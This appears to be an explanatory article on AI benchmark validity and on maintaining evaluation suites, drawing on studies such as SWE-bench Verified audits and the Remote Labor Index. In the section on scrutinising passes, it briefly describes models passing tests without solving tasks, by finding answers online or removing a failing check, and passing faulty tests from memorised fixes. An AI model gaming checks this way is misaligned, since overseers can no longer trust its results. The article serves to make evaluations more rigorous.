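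A model's performance can also vary a lot from one field to another. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, but calls it bad at software engineering. "Real work" is at least as broad a construct as "reasoning", so a buyer can't infer from a good overall result how a model will do in their own field.

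The choice of work also greatly affects scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects that includes architecture, video, audio and 3D design. People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. GPT-5.5 met this standard on 6.3% of projects, whereas OpenAI reported a score of 84.9% for it on GDPval. The two scores suggest very different conclusions about how close GPT-5.5 was to replacing professionals. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark was released.

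### Code that passes its tests

Software offers a more direct comparison, because a project's maintainers already decide which code is good enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

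Some of the rejected fixes were poorly written or broke other parts of the software. Passing the benchmark therefore shows only that the code satisfied a particular set of tests, which is not enough for a project to keep it. But the comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because a human programmer would normally revise the code after getting comments from the maintainer, and the models' code was judged without that step. The models tested were also older than those now on sale.

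A constant gap of this kind would have little effect on comparisons between models. If maintainers rejected half of every model's passing fixes, the model with the highest benchmark score would still produce the most fixes that maintainers accept. The comparison would be less reliable if one developer had trained its models to pass tests and another had trained them to write maintainable code.

### Rankings without a named construct

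Some researchers think a benchmark that ranks models correctly can be useful even if nobody can say what it measures. Similarly, the employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example can use a block-handling test without being interested in block handling itself.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the fullest case for this view of machine learning. In the introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the magazine, he thinks they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out many of the critics' complaints, including that models exploit quirks of the data and that results often don't carry over to the real world. Hardt accepts these complaints and tries to explain why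 benchmarks nevertheless drove so much progress.

Hardt's explanation relies mostly on image recognition. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay based on the book, he points out that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another but that model rankings often do. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, also did well on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

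ImageNet had many of the faults that *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* describes, such as categories borrowed from a word database. If its rankings held up on entirely different images, those faults can't have mattered much for choosing between designs. That is strong evidence for Hardt's view of ImageNet. But the ImageNot experiment retrained each design on the new data, while a company choosing a language model today compares finished products, which come with whatever training their developers gave them.

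Hardt himself thinks this weakens the case for language models. One developer may have prepared its model for the kind of task in the benchmark while another hasn't, so the ranking partly reflects preparation. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This suits a researcher who wants to know which model has more potential, but it is less useful to a buyer, who will use the model as it is and may not be able to train it.

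His second concern is benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, because adding a weak model can change which strong model comes first. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, and the leaderboard ranks them by average place. A leads with an average of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then model C joins, coming last on the three tasks that A won and between B and A on the other two. A's average becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B takes first place. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this, but it would give tasks with widely spread scores more influence on the order, as happened with the visual scores in IWR-Bench.

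The validity critics and Hardt disagree less than it may seem. Raji and colleagues explicitly don't deny that benchmarks are useful; they object to the claim that a benchmark measures general ability. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes one side as defending one use of a benchmark score and the other as attacking a different use of the same score. A developer can use the score as a compass, to see whether a change improved a model, but a regulator or a hospital needs something closer to a certificate that the model is good enough.

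Koyejo's main example is a 2019 experiment in which researchers collected new test images for ImageNet by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The old scores were good evidence of which models would be more accurate on new images, but poor evidence of how accurate they would be. Mistakes in these two uses also have different consequences. A developer misled by a ranking wastes some training, whereas wrongly certifying a model's accuracy can harm people who had no say in the decision.

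The distinction is helpful, but it doesn't fully justify relying on rankings of language models. A software company that chose a model by Epoch's overall index would pick GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, even though GPT-6 Astra is behind on the software engineering benchmarks. The index would probably be much better at distinguishing either of them from a model two years older. Anyone who relies on rankings therefore still has to show that they hold for the models and the work in question, which takes much of the same evidence as a claim about a construct.

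Ignoring the construct also makes it harder to tell when a benchmark's rankings will stop predicting results on other benchmarks. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, IFBench, which uses programs to check only the form of an answer, grouped with GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. An evaluator who knew that IFBench measures format compliance would expect that running it in place of GPQA to save money would stop working once developers trained for IFBench, because Pyatkin and colleagues' training raised a model's IFBench score without improving its arithmetic.

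## How to keep an evaluation suite true to its stated constructs

An evaluation suite is a set of tests that a team runs together on each new model. Most suites mix tests of several things, so the total score can rise even if the ability the team cares about hasn't improved.

Suppose a company wants a model that builds web pages like the loan calculator, and it compares its current model with a new one on 100 tests. Of these, 40 are presentation tests, which check things like whether a table fits on the screen. The other 60 are capability tests, which check whether the pages calculate correctly and their buttons work.

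| | Presentation tests passed (of 40) | Capability tests passed (of 60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| New model | 38 | 30 | 68 |

The separate scores show that the new model went from 60% to 95% on layout and stayed at 50% on making pages work. Someone who sees only the totals will think it is 14 points better at building web pages. A third model that passed 24 presentation tests and 44 capability tests would also total 68 and would be a much better choice for a lender that needs correct repayments.

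The two models may still differ somewhat in capability. If the new model passed six capability tests that the current one failed, and failed six that the current one passed, the measured difference would be zero, with a margin of about 11 points either way. The new model's higher total is not evidence of a gain in capability, because it comes entirely from layout.

### Making format a condition

Some teams make format a pass/fail gate instead of adding it to the score. The company could require 36 passes out of 40 on the presentation tests, then rank the models that qualify by capability alone. The new model would qualify and the current one wouldn't, but both would still have a capability score of 30. A gate is better than a combined total because it prevents a neat layout from making up for wrong repayments.

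A gate exaggerates small differences near the threshold. A model that passes such tests 90% of the time would still miss a threshold of 36 out of 40 in about 37% of runs. If the company also stopped reporting capability scores for models that fail the gate, it wouldn't see that its current model builds working pages as often as the new one and may only need help with layout.

Applying the gate to each page is riskier. Suppose a page passes the capability test only if it also displays properly, and that the current model's pages display properly 60% of the time and the new model's 95%, whether or not they work. The current model's 30 passes fall to 18, and the new model's 30 fall to 28 or 29. The new model's "capability" score is then more than 50% higher, although both models build the same number of working pages. The gated score is right for a company that publishes pages without looking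 at them, but it should have a name like "usable pages". A team that keeps the separate results for each page can calculate the gated score later.

### Write down the construct and tag every test

Evaluators should define the construct before they choose the tests. In NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, the first practice is to define the evaluation's objectives and the second is to select benchmarks that meet them, according to *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft from Princeton. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its July 2026 guidance on this draft. The network asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, list what they exclude, and measure any components separately.

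For the web-page suite, the construct could be "writing web pages whose calculations and controls work as requested", and the exclusions could be visual design, speed and security. When people disagree about a term, Bean and colleagues also suggest stating what doesn't count, for example that repeating memorized answers isn't reasoning. If the company decides that copying a well-known loan calculator from memory doesn't count, it has to write requests that no published calculator satisfies.

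The team then tags each test with the construct it measures. The two replacement checks, one changing an output's content and the other its form, are a better basis for the tag than the test's name. A "calculator test" that reads the repayment from a screenshot depends on both content and form, so the team should split it in two or leave it out of both scores.

The team reports one score for each tag. If managers insist on a single number, the team should fix the weight of each construct in advance. Otherwise, the weights depend on how many tests of each kind people happened to write.

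### Test format skill alone and allow retries

Capability tests have format requirements too. The company's software might accept a page only as one file inside a marked code block, and a model that splits it into two blocks would fail even if the page works. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the ability to follow such formats separately and allowing retries.

To test formatting alone, the company can give the model a finished page and ask for it back in the required format. The model has nothing to build, so a failure must come from the format or from careless copying. If the software can't find a page in the model's response, it can say so and ask for the same page again, without revealing whether the page worked. The company then reports the capability score before and after retries.

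Retries can also give a model a second chance at the problem itself. In the format-tax experiments, a second turn sometimes raised scores above those for free-form answers. A model with many unreadable answers would get more of these chances than other models, so the company should compare the two versions of each retried answer and count the second only if the page's code is unchanged.

Sometimes evaluators can remove the unwanted skill instead of measuring it. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring software evaluates. A model could answer the problem about Janet's ducks with (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, and an arithmetic error would no longer affect its score.

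### Check the extraction rule against outputs read by hand

To check an extraction rule, people read a sample of outputs, write down the answer in each and compare it with the one the software extracted. The sample should include answers marked right, wrong and unreadable. Even if 100 randomly chosen outputs contain no extraction errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

The sample also needs outputs from every model, because errors can be concentrated in one of them. In a vulnerability-scoring task that Berriche and colleagues audited, the prompt asked for the answer on the final line, but the software took the last answer it found anywhere in the response. The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the outputs in which at least one found an answer, and on 96.5% for one model.

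Stored answers need checking as well. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the stored answer, then had an automated system look up 998 of them in outside sources. It confirmed 238 errors and found 653 false alarms. Such disagreement is therefore a good way to find suspicious items, but adopting the majority answer would have introduced more errors than it fixed.

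### Report unreadable answers

A benchmark report should give the share of unreadable answers next to the score and explain how those answers were counted. In AthenaBench's vulnerability-scoring task, the original software left them out of the calculation. When Berriche and colleagues gave them the worst possible mark instead, scores fell for nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points. The worst possible mark can be unfair to a model whose answers were right but unreadable, so neither score is enough alone.

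If four of the company's 60 capability tests produced unreadable answers, it could report "30 passed, 26 failed, 4 unreadable". Readers would then know that the score is 50% if all four were wrong and 57% if all four were right.

### Look for causes outside the construct

The company should also sort the failures by cause. Suppose 19 of the new model's 30 failures are pages with wrong calculations or dead buttons, four are unreadable, three hit a length limit, and four are working pages that a faulty test rejected. The last three groups, 11 failures in all, don't show that the model can't build a working page. Bean and colleagues treat this kind of analysis as evidence about validity, because failures on a good benchmark should mostly show a lack of the ability it is meant to measure.

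Passes need the same scrutiny. The International Network lists several ways for models to pass without solving the task, such as finding the answers online or removing a check that fails. For *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools, its guidance refers readers to a 2025 paper by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether solving a task requires the ability in question and whether passing the test means the agent solved the task. One benchmark they examined, τ-bench, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks.

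An easy way to look for this fault is to run the suite on a "model" that does nothing. An empty web page will pass a test that checks that no text runs off the screen, but if it also passes any capability tests, those tests need fixing.

### Compare new tests with existing ones

Before adding a group of tests, the team can use the relabeling test that Desai and colleagues applied to BBQ to check whether the group ranks models more like the capability tests or the presentation tests. Desai and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to look more closely at a benchmark, not as proof that it is invalid.

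Small teams can't rely on this step, because they rarely have results for enough models. With ten models, two unrelated tests can easily show a correlation of 0.3 or more by chance. Published results for a larger set of models can help if they include a benchmark that measures the same construct.

Very high agreement between a new test and existing ones can also be a reason not to add it. In the cybersecurity audit, a single pattern accounted for 95.25% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 tasks. Berriche and colleagues conclude that adding tasks can enlarge a benchmark without measuring much that is new.

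### What the eight recommendations cost

Most of these steps overlap with the eight recommendations that Bean and colleagues drew from their review. The researchers don't rank the recommendations by the resources they require, but each has a part that most teams can manage and a part that takes more money or expert time. The division below is a rough estimate.

| Recommendation | Cheap part | Costly part |
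|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Writing a definition and exclusions | Testing each component separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Testing format skill alone | Checking the extraction rule by hand |
| Build a representative dataset | Drawing items at random from an existing pool | Writing and reviewing new items |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Stating where items came from | Running the original benchmark for comparison |
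| Prepare for contamination | Adding a canary string | Keeping items private and replacing leaked ones |
| Use statistics to compare models | Calculating margins of error | Having enough items to detect small gains |
| Analyze errors | Sorting a few dozen failures | Having experts review disputed ones |
| Justify construct validity | Explaining the choice of tasks and scoring | Testing the score against real work |

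A *canary string* is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can find those files in training data and remove them. It is easy to add, but it works only if developers search for it and nobody copies the items without it.

Defining the phenomenon, documenting reused data and calculating margins of error take the least work. Building a representative dataset and protecting it against contamination take the most, since somebody has to keep writing good items. The work of justifying validity varies, because a rationale can be written in an afternoon but a study of whether scores predict real work could take months. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, but they ask makers to publish the checklist with a reason for each item they skipped.

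Official guidance leaves much of this to the evaluator's judgment. NIST lists construct validity among the open questions in AI measurement. AI 800-2 came out in January 2026 as a draft for comment, and the International Network was still citing that version in July. In November, NIST released a draft on uplift studies, a different kind of evaluation that tests how much AI helps people carry out a task, titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

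### How suites drift

A suite can match its definition when it is new and stop matching it later, even if nobody changes the definition. One reason is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart and their scores are near the highest it seems to allow. They measured this on 60 text benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

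S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap

S is close to 1 when the gap is small enough to be noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with S at 0.7 or above.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a benchmark with 400 questions. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points and S = 0.24, which counts as low. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 20, to stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results. This raises the standard error to 7.5 points and S to 0.93, which counts as very high. When they tried the full number of questions instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the overall ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. The index is therefore better for comparing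 benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower S for the same gap. Their advice to use larger test sets is still sound, because a larger set can detect smaller differences.

Akhtar and colleagues' finding that private test sets don't slow saturation is weaker, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Privacy can still help by making questions harder to memorize, but it can't stop models from getting better at the task. They point out that saturation is good news when scores converge for that reason, because models can now do what the benchmark tests.

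Leaked items are a second cause of drift, since models can increasingly answer them from memory. The usual protection is to keep items private, which NIST now does too. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program that tests models on data they couldn't have seen in advance, starting with models that handle images and text.

Scores can also change because a team repairs its scoring software. If the team fixes an extraction rule that rejected `$18`, the next model will score higher than the last even if it is no better. The team can avoid this by re-scoring the old model's stored outputs, which is one reason Berriche and colleagues recommend keeping them.

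Finally, people tend to add tests that are easy to automate. The International Network wants evaluators to decide explicitly whether automated grading suits the construct. Suppose the company's suite started with 60 capability tests and ten presentation tests, and engineers added 30 more presentation tests because each took a few minutes to write. At the pass rates in the first table, the new model would have gained five percentage points on the original suite. It gains 14 on the larger one, because presentation tests now make up two fifths of the suite instead of a seventh.

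### How SWE-bench Verified stopped measuring coding ability

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, shows how leaks and faulty tests can spoil a carefully reviewed benchmark. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, and kept 500. It became a standard test of coding ability. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark was responsible for the slowdown.

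OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so working fixes that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

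Those percentages add up to about 82 faulty problems. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. A higher score would have required passing faulty tests, which a model can do if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, so it stopped reporting scores and asked other developers to do the same.

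The case for dropping the benchmark is strong, but the audit doesn't measure all of the benchmark's faults. OpenAI picked problems that o3 had trouble with, so it was likely to find tests that reject good code and to miss tests that accept bad code. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed, which suggests that tests that accept bad code are common too.

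The replacement benchmark also needed audits. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but it later found many broken problems there too.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems. In February 2026 it substantially upgraded its *scaffold*, the software through which a model reads files and runs code, so the same model may score differently before and after the upgrade.

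### Versions, retirement and replacement

Readers can use version numbers to see which scores they can compare. The International Network recommends three-part numbers such as 1.0.0. The first part changes when the evaluation's design changes significantly, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes.

That scheme can mislead when someone fixes a scoring bug, because a one-line change to an extraction rule can move scores more than 20 new tests would. It is safer to change only the third number if every stored output keeps its score, and otherwise to change the first or second and re-score the old outputs. The version should cover the prompt, length limit and other settings as well as the tests. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine such settings in each of eight benchmarks and couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone.

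The following rules cover the most common problems with individual tests.

| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The test is faulty | Repair it and re-score stored outputs, or remove it from every model's score |
| The test has leaked | Stop counting it and write a new private test of the same construct |
| Nearly every model passes | Move it to a regression set and add harder tests of the same construct |
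| The test measures something else | Change its tag and recalculate past scores |
| Nobody can say what the test measures | Remove it |

A *regression set* contains tests that models already pass, and a team runs it to check whether an update has broken anything. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents separates these tests from capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement. Once an agent passes a capability test nearly every time, the test can move to the regression set. This division depends on how a team uses a test, not what the test measures, so a regression set can contain both presentation tests and calculation tests. Each test therefore needs a second tag for its use.

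A team should look for faults in tests that models pass as well as in tests they fail. In the web-page example, removing the four faulty tests among the new model's failures raises its score from 50% to 30 out of 56, or 54%. If the team also checks the passes and finds three tests that accept broken pages, the score becomes 27 out of 53, or 51%. A team that inspects only failures will nearly always raise its scores. Ideally, the people who judge a test don't know which models passed it.

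Public leaderboards retire tests too. Artificial Analysis keeps a list of "legacy" evaluations, which now includes GPQA, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1. All three were in the data Zhu took from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. IFBench, the test of format instructions, is still in use but doesn't count toward the site's main index.

### The cost of changing a suite

Replacing tests makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. If a model scored 50% on last year's tests and its successor scores 48% on this year's, the successor may be worse or the new tests may be harder. Running the same models on both versions of the suite helps show which. If the older model gets only 42% on the new tests, its successor has probably improved.

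A team has to do this while it still has access to the old model, because companies withdraw commercial models. The team can apply a new scoring rule to a withdrawn model's stored outputs, but it can't find out how the model would have answered new questions. Some teams may prefer to keep a core of private tests unchanged for several years. This simplifies comparisons, but the tests will gradually become too easy and may leak.

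Review also takes a lot of work. OpenAI's original selection of problems for SWE-bench Verified required nearly 5,100 individual reviews, and the audit of 138 problems took at least 828 more. For the web-page suite, reading all 60 capability outputs from each of two models would take about six hours at three minutes per output, which is manageable for most companies.

Detecting small gains takes many more tests. With 60 tests, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and reducing that to five points takes about 385 tests. NIST's AI 800-3 describes statistical models that often estimate the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and demonstrates them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. But better statistics can't make up for kinds of web page that the tests leave out.

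Small suites also make it hard to follow the International Network's advice to adjust prompts on one set of items and report results on another. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the items for adjustment as a starting point. In a suite of 60 capability tests, this would leave 12 to 18 for the final score, with a margin of error of 23 to 28 points. A small team would do better to adjust its prompts on extra examples that don't count toward the score.

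A team with too many tests can save money by running only the most informative ones. Ai2 found that 10% of the questions in its 16 benchmarks gave nearly the same results on models' reasoning and safety as the full set. But it chose the questions that best distinguished between models released by March 2025, and they may not distinguish between newer ones as well. Ai2 also warns that someone could use the same information to remove the most revealing safety questions and leave a test that an unsafe model would pass.

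When a team cuts a capability suite to reduce its cost, the smaller risk is that the remaining tests no longer cover the construct. If most of the loan-calculator tests measure the same skill, a program that selects informative questions might keep several of them and drop the only booking-form test. The team can prevent this by setting a minimum number of tests for each part of the construct's written definition before cutting any.
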